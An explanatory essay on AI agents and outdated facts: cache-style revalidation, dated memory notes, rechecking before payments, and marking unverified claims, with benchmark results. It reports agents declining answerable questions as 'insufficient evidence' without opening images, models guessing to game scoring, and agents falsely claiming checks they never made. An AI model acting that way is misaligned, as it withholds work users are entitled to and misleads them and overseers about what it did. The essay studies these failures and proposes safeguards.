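Several other rules for caches also suit agents. A cache without a clock must revalidate a stored copy before each use, and an agent that doesn't know the time should recheck a fact just as often. After a request changes a page on the server, the cache must stop relying on its old copy. Similarly, an agent that has just booked one of two remaining seats should discard its note that two are left. A server can forbid the use of expired copies, for instance where using one could make a payment silently fail. If the cache then can't reach the server, it must report an error. An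 agent should likewise stop if it can't recheck a price before an irreversible payment.

The analogy fails because most facts have no declared lifetime. A written quote may have an expiry date, but the name of a company's chief executive does not. When a server gives no expiry time, a cache may estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. For facts, this estimate can be far too long. By 20 July 2026, the start date for the EU's duties on high-risk AI had stood for almost two years. The 10% rule would have let an agent that checked the date that day reuse it for about ten weeks, but the date changed a week later.

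Revalidation confirms only that a copy matches the page on the server. If the seller hasn't updated the page, the agent still gets an outdated fact.

### Decisions overtaken by news

An agent can easily recheck a fare because it knows which page to open. But a plan can also fail because of news the agent had no reason to look for. Merimi and colleagues tested this with fictional decisions and news, so no model could answer from memory.

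In one example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity grid operator announces emergency work at a substation from 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, so the restaurant will close. The assistant can change the plan until 19:00, but 30 notices appear before then, and the one about the substation mentions neither the restaurant nor the district.

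The researchers' system keeps a ledger of open decisions, with the times, evidence and background facts for each. A program compares every new notice with the ledger and attaches it to the three decisions it matches best. At the deadline, a model reads the attached notices and keeps or changes its choice. In one version, Claude also writes "watch conditions" when the decision is made. These are three to eight events that would ruin the plan, such as a power cut at a particular substation, and the program matches notices against them too.

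The table gives results for the 128 decisions in the set where news often referred to a choice indirectly. Half of the decisions needed changing, and the other half came with notices that looked relevant but weren't, such as a closure that ended before dinner.

| Notices the model received | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
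| Those that named the chosen option | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Keyword matches with the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, with background facts added | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, with watch conditions instead | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| All notices | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Only related notices, from the answer key | 100% | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |

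The researchers present the first row as confirming their theory, but that result follows from the test's design. No change was needed in half the cases, so a model that never changes its answer is right in that half.

In the other rows, Claude mostly needed to receive the right notices. The weaker models received them too, but abandoned plans they should have kept. Even with only related notices, Qwen kept just 41% of the sound plans. Qwen and Ministral both abandoned all 16 plans whose disruption would end before the activity began. A simple program can compare those times. In a different set of 75 decisions, filtering out notices about disruptions that would start too late to affect the plan raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

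In the researchers' set of 75, giving Claude every notice took four times as many input tokens per decision as giving it only keyword matches (about 8,100 compared with 2,000) and did not improve accuracy (96.0% compared with 97.3%).

In ordinary life, far fewer than half of all plans need changing. At the rates in the last row, Qwen, a weaker model, would do better to ignore news related to its plans unless more than about 37% of those plans needed changing. The ledger treats every notice as true, so a false report could make an agent cancel a good booking. Merimi and colleagues recommend checking sources and asking the user to confirm important changes.

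### How agents misjudge elapsed time

An agent may not notice that a tool result has become old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations. In each conversation, the agent had already used a tool and could answer the user's last question from the earlier result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation that differed only in the delay before that question. The delays were around three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock prices, and around three minutes, three days and three months for regulations.

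At least five people reviewed each version and judged whether the agent should call the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and scored 18 models on how well they matched that preference. The score averages a model's success rate on cases where people wanted a new call and its success rate on cases where they didn't, so a model that always or never calls the tool gets 50%.

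The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps led most models to call the tool more often in both kinds of case, so the models became more cautious without getting much better at telling the cases apart. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed, which suggests that they partly judged elapsed time by the number of messages.

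Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", raised scores by 4 points at most. A general reminder to consider the time did little. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Further training on people's choices greatly improved five small models' scores, including on scenarios the models had not seen.

These scores measure agreement with people, and people can misjudge how fast something changes. The paper also gives two conflicting figures, 1,112 and 1,904, for the number of cases in which people preferred a new call. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Still, 65% is a poor result, because the researchers had removed the cases that people found difficult.

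The safest remedy is to have the software that runs the agent, rather than the model, do the arithmetic. The software can record when each result arrived, calculate the result's age, and block a payment that relies on a price older than a set limit. *ChronoState* (2026) explores another approach, supplying the elapsed time through a hidden input instead of the visible prompt.

### Notes, summaries and handovers

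Many agents save notes between sessions, so months can pass between checking a fact and acting on it. An agent may then have two conflicting notes, such as "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If the notes aren't dated, the agent can't tell which is newer.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this with facts from Wikidata that had changed at least once. When a search ranked the notes only by similarity to the question, an outdated note came first 53% of the time. Two models then answered 468 questions from the notes they were given:

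| Notes given to the model | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | With years | GLM-4.6, no dates | With years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five most similar | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| The same, with the newer of the top two first | 32.9% | 95.7% | 67.7% | 94.4% |
| Notes from a store that overwrites old versions | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.0% |

Showing the year solved most of the problem with almost no overhead. Putting the newer note first without its date made Qwen perform worse, since the order was not explained. These results are probably better than an agent would get in practice, because the years were accurate and the latest note was always the true one.

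Overwriting old notes worked slightly better, but the software must recognize that two notes concern the same fact. When later notes used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the simple name-matching method in the last row found a current note first only 17% of the time, down from 97%. Overwriting also destroys the history, and *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory may still be valid as a historical record. An agent that keeps the old price with its dates can still say what a subscription cost in 2024.

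Existing memory products don't always use dates. Murshed found that neither tested version of Mem0 returned a date showing when a note was valid. Graphiti marked outdated notes, but its default search didn't use the marks. Using them raised the accuracy of a model's answers from 59% to 89% in a test of 150 facts.

Dating each fact is not enough when a change in one fact undermines another. In an example from *STALE*, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Both notes can be correctly dated, but the agent still has to infer that it shouldn't suggest cycling this week. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. When one fact had simply replaced another, it recognized the outdated one 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% of the time if the user's question assumed the old fact was still true. Some of the scenarios are debatable.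 In one, a scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat count as evidence that a user no longer lives in Portland, though the user might be on holiday.

A fact can also lose its date when an agent summarizes its notes or passes them to another agent. Suppose one agent reads a price on Monday and writes "$20 on Monday". On Wednesday it shortens this to "$20", and on Friday a second agent reports the four-day-old price as "$20 as of Friday".

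Caches avoid this by adding up the time a copy has spent in every cache along the way. Copying doesn't reset the age, but confirmation from the original server does. Fielding and colleagues warn that a missing age doesn't mean the server was contacted. Agents should follow both rules, so the second agent should report Monday's date or open the price page itself, and should treat an undated note as old.

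### When to recheck

When an agent saves a fact or passes it on, it should include the record of its check, especially the as-of date. If the source gives an expiry date or announces a change, the agent should include that as well.

An agent should recheck facts just before any action it can't undo, but only those that could have changed and would alter the plan. For a trip, that includes the fare but not the location of the airport. If the user can cancel a hotel free of charge until 18:00 on the day before the trip, the agent should make its last check shortly before that deadline. The more of these facts a plan relies on, the more likely it is that at least one has changed.

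One well-timed check prevents most mistakes. In the fare example, the price has a 15% chance of having changed by 10:40. If an unnoticed change would cost the user $30, the last check prevents an average loss of about $4.50, far more than the 12 cents assumed earlier for a search. Checking every minute from 10:00 would cost about 80 cents in fees alone and prevent almost no further mistakes, because the last check replaces all the earlier ones. Earlier checks help mainly when the user would need time to find an alternative, as with a cancelled train.

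If the fare has risen, the agent should tell the user before paying: "The fare was $180 at 10:00 and is now $210. Should I still book it?" The user's approval of $180 doesn't cover a higher price. But the fare can change again while the agent waits for an answer. The agent can avoid repeated questions by asking for a maximum price at the start. It can then book at any fare up to that limit and mention the change afterwards.

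## Marking what could not be verified

Even a careful agent will finish some tasks with claims it could not confirm. For example, a price page might not load, two official sources might disagree, or the answer might be in an account only the user can open. The agent can still include such a claim if it adds a mark, which is a short note on how well the evidence supports the claim.

### Different words for different evidence

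"This may be out of date" is a poor mark because it fits several situations that require the reader to do different things. The table gives better wording for each, using an invented museum as the example.

| What the agent has | What it should write |
|---|---|
| An official source, opened today | "An adult ticket costs £18", with a link to the price page |
| Only an older source | "An adult ticket cost £18 in March 2025, according to the museum's leaflet. I found no newer price." |
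| Sources in conflict | "The museum's price page lists £18, but its booking page charges £20." |
| Only its memory | "I remember a price of £18 from about 2024, but I haven't looked it up." |
| No means of checking | "I can't see which discounts your membership includes. The ticket desk can tell you." |

When sources conflict, the agent should also say which one it would rely on and why. For example, it could tell a visitor to budget £20 because that is the price on the booking page, where they will pay.

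Agents can easily mistake a claim they haven't checked for one they can't check. This happened often in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions about changes to land from four decades of satellite images. The agents could always report that the evidence was insufficient. On one group of questions that did have answers, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra reported this in 30%, 39% and 43% of runs, respectively. They typically gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image, compared with five to ten calls when they answered.

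The evidence was often sufficient when a model declined to answer. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 of these questions in all three of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of the 28 correctly every time. On questions that required a map, the cautious models were right in 85% to 98% of the runs they answered, compared with 76% to 78% for two models that rarely declined. Some of that advantage probably came from skipping the harder questions. Agents were also wrong to report "insufficient evidence" about images they had not opened.

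Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 allows Claude to say that it has no access to something, such as the user's calendar or files, only after it has searched its available tools and found none that would help. An agent should likewise try to check a fact before telling the user that it can't.

### A paragraph with four claims

A useful mark appears next to the claim and includes what the agent did not check, why not, how old the information is, and where the reader can check the claim.

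Suppose a recruitment company in Dublin is applying for a grant to buy software that ranks job applicants. On 10 November 2026 it asks an agent for the main facts, and the agent answers from memory:

> Applications for the grant close on 30 November. The software costs €40 per user per month. The EU's duties for high-risk hiring software have applied since 2 August 2026. Turning off "Improve our models" in the privacy settings keeps applicants' data out of AI training.

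All four sentences sound equally certain. The agent then checks them, with different results:

- **Deadline.** The funder's own page confirms the date and adds a time, 17:00.
- **Price.** The seller's price page won't load. A reseller's page from March lists €40 before VAT.
- **Law.** The claim is wrong, because the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.
- **Setting.** The seller's help page describes the setting, but some plans don't include it, and the agent can't see the company's account.

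The agent can now write a better paragraph, with links to the sources it opened:

> Applications for the grant close on 30 November 2026 at 17:00 Irish time. The software cost €40 per user per month before VAT in March 2026, according to a reseller. I couldn't load the seller's own price page today, so I'd confirm the price there before putting it in the budget. The EU's main duties for high-risk hiring software start on 2 December 2027. According to the help page, last updated in September, the switch that keeps applicants' data out of AI training is under "Privacy". I can't see your account, but your administrator can tell you whether your company's plan has it.

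The new version is about twice as long, but only the price and the setting are marked, because the agent opened an official source for both the deadline and the law.

The sentence about the law shows why marking a fact as unverified can't replace checking it. If the agent had kept the remembered date and added "this may have changed", the company might still have believed the duties already applied to it.

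### Answering without search

Some agents have no search tool, and users sometimes turn search off. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions for this case, but they ask for different answers.

Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7's knowledge is reliable up to the end of January 2026. It asks Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. For a fact such as who holds an office, Claude should give the latest answer it remembers, say it may be outdated, and direct the user to web search. If a user mentions something that may have happened after January 2026, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it, because it can't verify the claim without search.

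In another sentence of the same prompt, Anthropic goes too far by asking Claude to say when it is not "absolutely certain" that what it recalls is true and relevant. If Claude followed this literally, it would add a caveat to almost every answer. Anthropic reduces the problem by also telling Claude to keep caveats brief and to mention its knowledge cutoff only when it matters.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* offers developers an instruction for when a model has no tools and facts such as prices, releases or policies may have changed. The model should "answer in general terms and state that details may have changed" and never make up exact figures when it is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* adds that a model should not automatically treat missing evidence as a factual "no". When a model has little evidence for a draft, OpenAI recommends placeholders or clearly labeled assumptions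 instead of invented details.

The two approaches lead to different answers about the EU's duties for hiring software. Under Anthropic's instructions, a model with a January 2026 cutoff could answer: "As of January 2026, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed a postponement. Check whether it passed." Under OpenAI's, it might answer that the EU is phasing in such duties and that the dates may have changed. The dated answer is more useful because it tells the user what to look for, but the vaguer one is safer when a user might copy a figure without its mark, for example by putting last year's grant deadline in a calendar. An agent can usually get both benefits by stating the old fact in the past tense, as in "Last year's deadline was in late November."

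### Why models guess

Developers ask models to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models usually reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, it scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing raises its average score even when *p* is 1%. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because when it finds nothing, a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know".

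Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then:

*E* = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 60% confidence, answering would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to decline. At 90% confidence, answering would average 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

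For a fact that changes, *p* has to be the chance that the answer is right today. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to a subscription price from ten months ago. If it ignores the price's age, its expected score for answering is 0.8 points. By the earlier estimate, only about 19% of such prices last ten months, so its true chance of being right is about 18% and its average score is about −2.3. A test can teach a model to account for age only if it includes facts that changed after the model's cutoff and has an up-to-date answer key, because an outdated key would reward the stale answer.

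The proposal also leaves out dated answers. "It cost $20 in 2024" may be the most useful thing a model without search can offer, but a grader looking for today's price would count it as wrong or as no answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. They argue from incentives and did not train models under both scoring rules to see how much difference the penalty makes. Scoring is probably not the only cause of guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that optimizing models for helpfulness suppresses refusals even when a question has no answer.

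*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training questions whose correct response is "I don't know". These include questions that ask about current statistics, policies or regulatory records without giving a clear date or version. This response makes sense for a model that has to answer from memory, but an agent with search should look up the current information. A developer who trains a model this way therefore also has to teach it when to search instead of answering "I don't know".

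### How often models admit that they don't know

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether models recognize that a fact is newer than their information. It gave them a copy, from 31 March 2025, of the wiki for *Minecraft*, a video game that regularly gets new items. The copy contained the answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions. The other 300 were about things the wiki covered only later, such as copper horse armor, and the right response was to admit that the information was missing.

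One question was how many points of protection copper horse armor gives, and the answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents didn't contain the answer and listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Llama 3.3 70B, answering from memory, made up the number 8. Qwen3 32B claimed that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this last kind of reply a premise denial. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it denied Maduro's capture.

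The researchers tested 27 models, some of them both with and without a reasoning step before the answer. The table gives the averages.

| What the model could use | Admitted that it didn't know (300 questions) | Accuracy on the other 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Memory and one search of the old wiki | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Memory and up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped models notice missing information, perhaps because it returned a list of armor that didn't include copper. Further searches barely improved accuracy and made models less likely to decline to answer. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. When it could search again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. A mark should therefore name what the source describes, so that the reader can spot a substitution.

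When models relied on memory, reasoning before answering did not make them admit ignorance more often. Of the 13 models whose reasoning could be switched on or off, eight admitted ignorance significantly less often with it on, and none did so significantly more often. Where they stopped admitting ignorance, they mostly denied the question's premise instead. Larger and newer models were no better at admitting ignorance, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

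*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions they should not have answered definitively. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. On FreshQA questions whose answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs, models that gave more correct answers overall tended to abstain less.

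Models are much better at admitting what they don't know when a test invites them to. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month since January 2023. When "I don't know" was an option, five models chose it for 64% to 96.4% of the questions about January to September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra choosing it most often. Their overall accuracy fell because they guessed less, but they were right more often when they did answer.

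The two tests differ in ways that may explain the gap. A question about a share price has to name a period, which is a clue that the fact may be too recent for the model to have learned. Thakur and colleagues removed questions that contained a date or words such as "new", and they did not warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. An easy precaution is therefore to give an agent today's date and tell it that unfamiliar things may be new, although neither study tested that exact instruction.

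A high rate of declining isn't good in itself. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer included and then without it. When the right answer was included, one ChatGPT model never declined, the Claude models declined 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT's Astra model 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. A model that doesn't know the subject should decline in both cases, so a small rise is not always a fault. But Astra's high rate suggests that its 96.4% on recent financial facts partly reflects a general habit of declining.

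Training a model to abstain more can also make it withhold good answers. Thakur and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained to abstain. The training mostly made the model more cautious about everything. The trained version abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the original, but it attempted only 44% of the questions it could have answered.

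### How readers respond to hedges

A mark is useful only if readers act on it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web before giving their own answers.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

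| How the answer showed uncertainty | Effect compared with the plain answer |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | People were less confident in their own answers |
| A score for each step | People were less confident and also checked other sources less |
| Shading on individual words | People agreed with the AI more often |

None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate, though the questions may have been too hard for the displays to help. Worryingly, people who saw a score for each step did less checking of their own, and seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. The scores came from the model itself, and the researchers deliberately did not select accurate ones, because current models are often overconfident. A reader who relied on the scores could easily have accepted a wrong answer.

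The wording of a hedge also matters. In an earlier experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal hedge had a weaker effect. This is a reason for an agent to write "I couldn't open the price page" instead of "the price may vary".

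Both experiments concern a model's confidence, and neither tested a mark that gives a date or explains why a check failed. Such a mark may work better than a score because it gives the reader something specific to do, but this is still a guess.

### Do marks help the reader or the speaker?

Readers often ignore marks when the same warning appears everywhere. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots all warn users about mistakes, and that users often accept wrong answers anyway. General disclaimers still have some use, since they also cite research by Metzger and colleagues that found describing a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust.

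An agent's marks are easier to act on when there are few of them. Suppose an agent has verified all but two of the 20 claims in an answer. If it marks only those two, a careful reader has two claims to look up, but if it hedges all 20, the reader has to check every claim or, more likely, checks none.

Marks could also make people trust an agent less. That is desirable when the agent is wrong, and may not happen when it is right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But a model's stated confidence is often unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged about 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Readers who notice this will rightly stop believing the numbers. "The price page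 wouldn't load" is a better mark than "94% confident" because it describes an event that can be checked in the agent's records.

The most serious objection to marks is that they protect the speaker. An agent that writes "Please verify this" may be leaving the user work it should have done itself. This is easier to notice if the agent has to give a reason with each mark. "The page requires a login" is a good reason, but "I haven't searched" is a poor one if the agent can still search.

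Marks can similarly protect companies. A business that prints a warning next to every answer may feel less pressure to correct the outdated policies its chatbot repeats.

### What Wikipedia and news agencies do

A Wikipedia article can go years without a thorough revision, so Wikipedia's style guide discourages words such as "currently" and "recently" and recommends giving a date, as in "as of November 2026". Editors can insert the phrase with a template, a short piece of code that also adds the article to a hidden list, for that month, of articles with statements that may have become outdated. Other editors can then work through the oldest lists. An agent that keeps notes can date and list its statements in the same way, so that readers can see how old a fact is and the agent can find the facts it needs to check again.

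Wikipedia also has separate tags for different problems with evidence. "Citation needed" means that a claim has no source. "Verification needed" means that it has one, but someone still has to check that the source supports the claim. "Failed verification" means that an editor read the source and found that it doesn't support the claim. The next editor can see from the tag what needs to be done. But a tag can stay in an article for years without anyone fixing the problem.

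News agencies more often face claims that are too new to confirm. When a government announces that its army has taken a town, an agency may attribute the claim to the government and add that it could not independently verify the claim. Reuters often gives more detail about videos from war zones. It might report that it confirmed the location by matching buildings and roads to satellite images, but could not confirm the date.

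Readers can't tell from "could not be independently verified" whether reporters tried for a week or had only ten minutes before publication. They may assume that a news agency made a serious attempt, but they have less reason to assume this about an AI agent. An agent should therefore say what it tried: "I found the ministry's statement and two news reports that repeat it, but no independent confirmation." It should state this separately from any as-of date, because a claim can be an hour old and still have only one source.

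### Claiming a check that never happened

"I checked the official site" is a factual claim, and making it falsely does more harm than leaving the fact unmarked, because readers who might have looked the fact up probably won't if they believe the agent already has.

An agent can misrepresent what it checked without inventing a whole search. It might write "according to the company's website" after reading only an excerpt on a results page, or put today's date next to a remembered price. It might write "no such rule exists" when it only failed to find one. "I found no such rule on the agency's website" would be accurate and would show the user where the agent had looked.

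Developers can forbid some of this in the prompt. In a sample prompt for research agents, OpenAI tells the model not to invent citations, and not to cite web sources if the user has asked it not to browse. OpenAI also tells it to say clearly when it can't verify something and to explain what it did find. These instructions are weak protection, however, because they rely on the model to detect its own mistakes.

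The software that runs the agent provides a stronger safeguard because it already records every page the agent opens. It can insert the address and time of each check into the answer, so the model doesn't have to remember them. It can also search a draft for phrases such as "I checked" or "as of today" and compare them with the record. If the agent says it checked a price but never opened a page about it, the software can send the draft back. This method catches only claims of checks that never took place. A page the agent did open may not support the claim, so someone or something still has to compare the two.

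Agents also need to mark what they couldn't verify when the answer goes into a database instead of a paragraph. In an example of extracting data from documents, OpenAI tells the model to leave a field empty rather than guess when the source lacks the information. But an empty field for a contract's end date could mean that the contract has none, that the agent couldn't open the file or that it never looked. A second field can record the reason, with values such as "not in source", "could not open" and "not checked".
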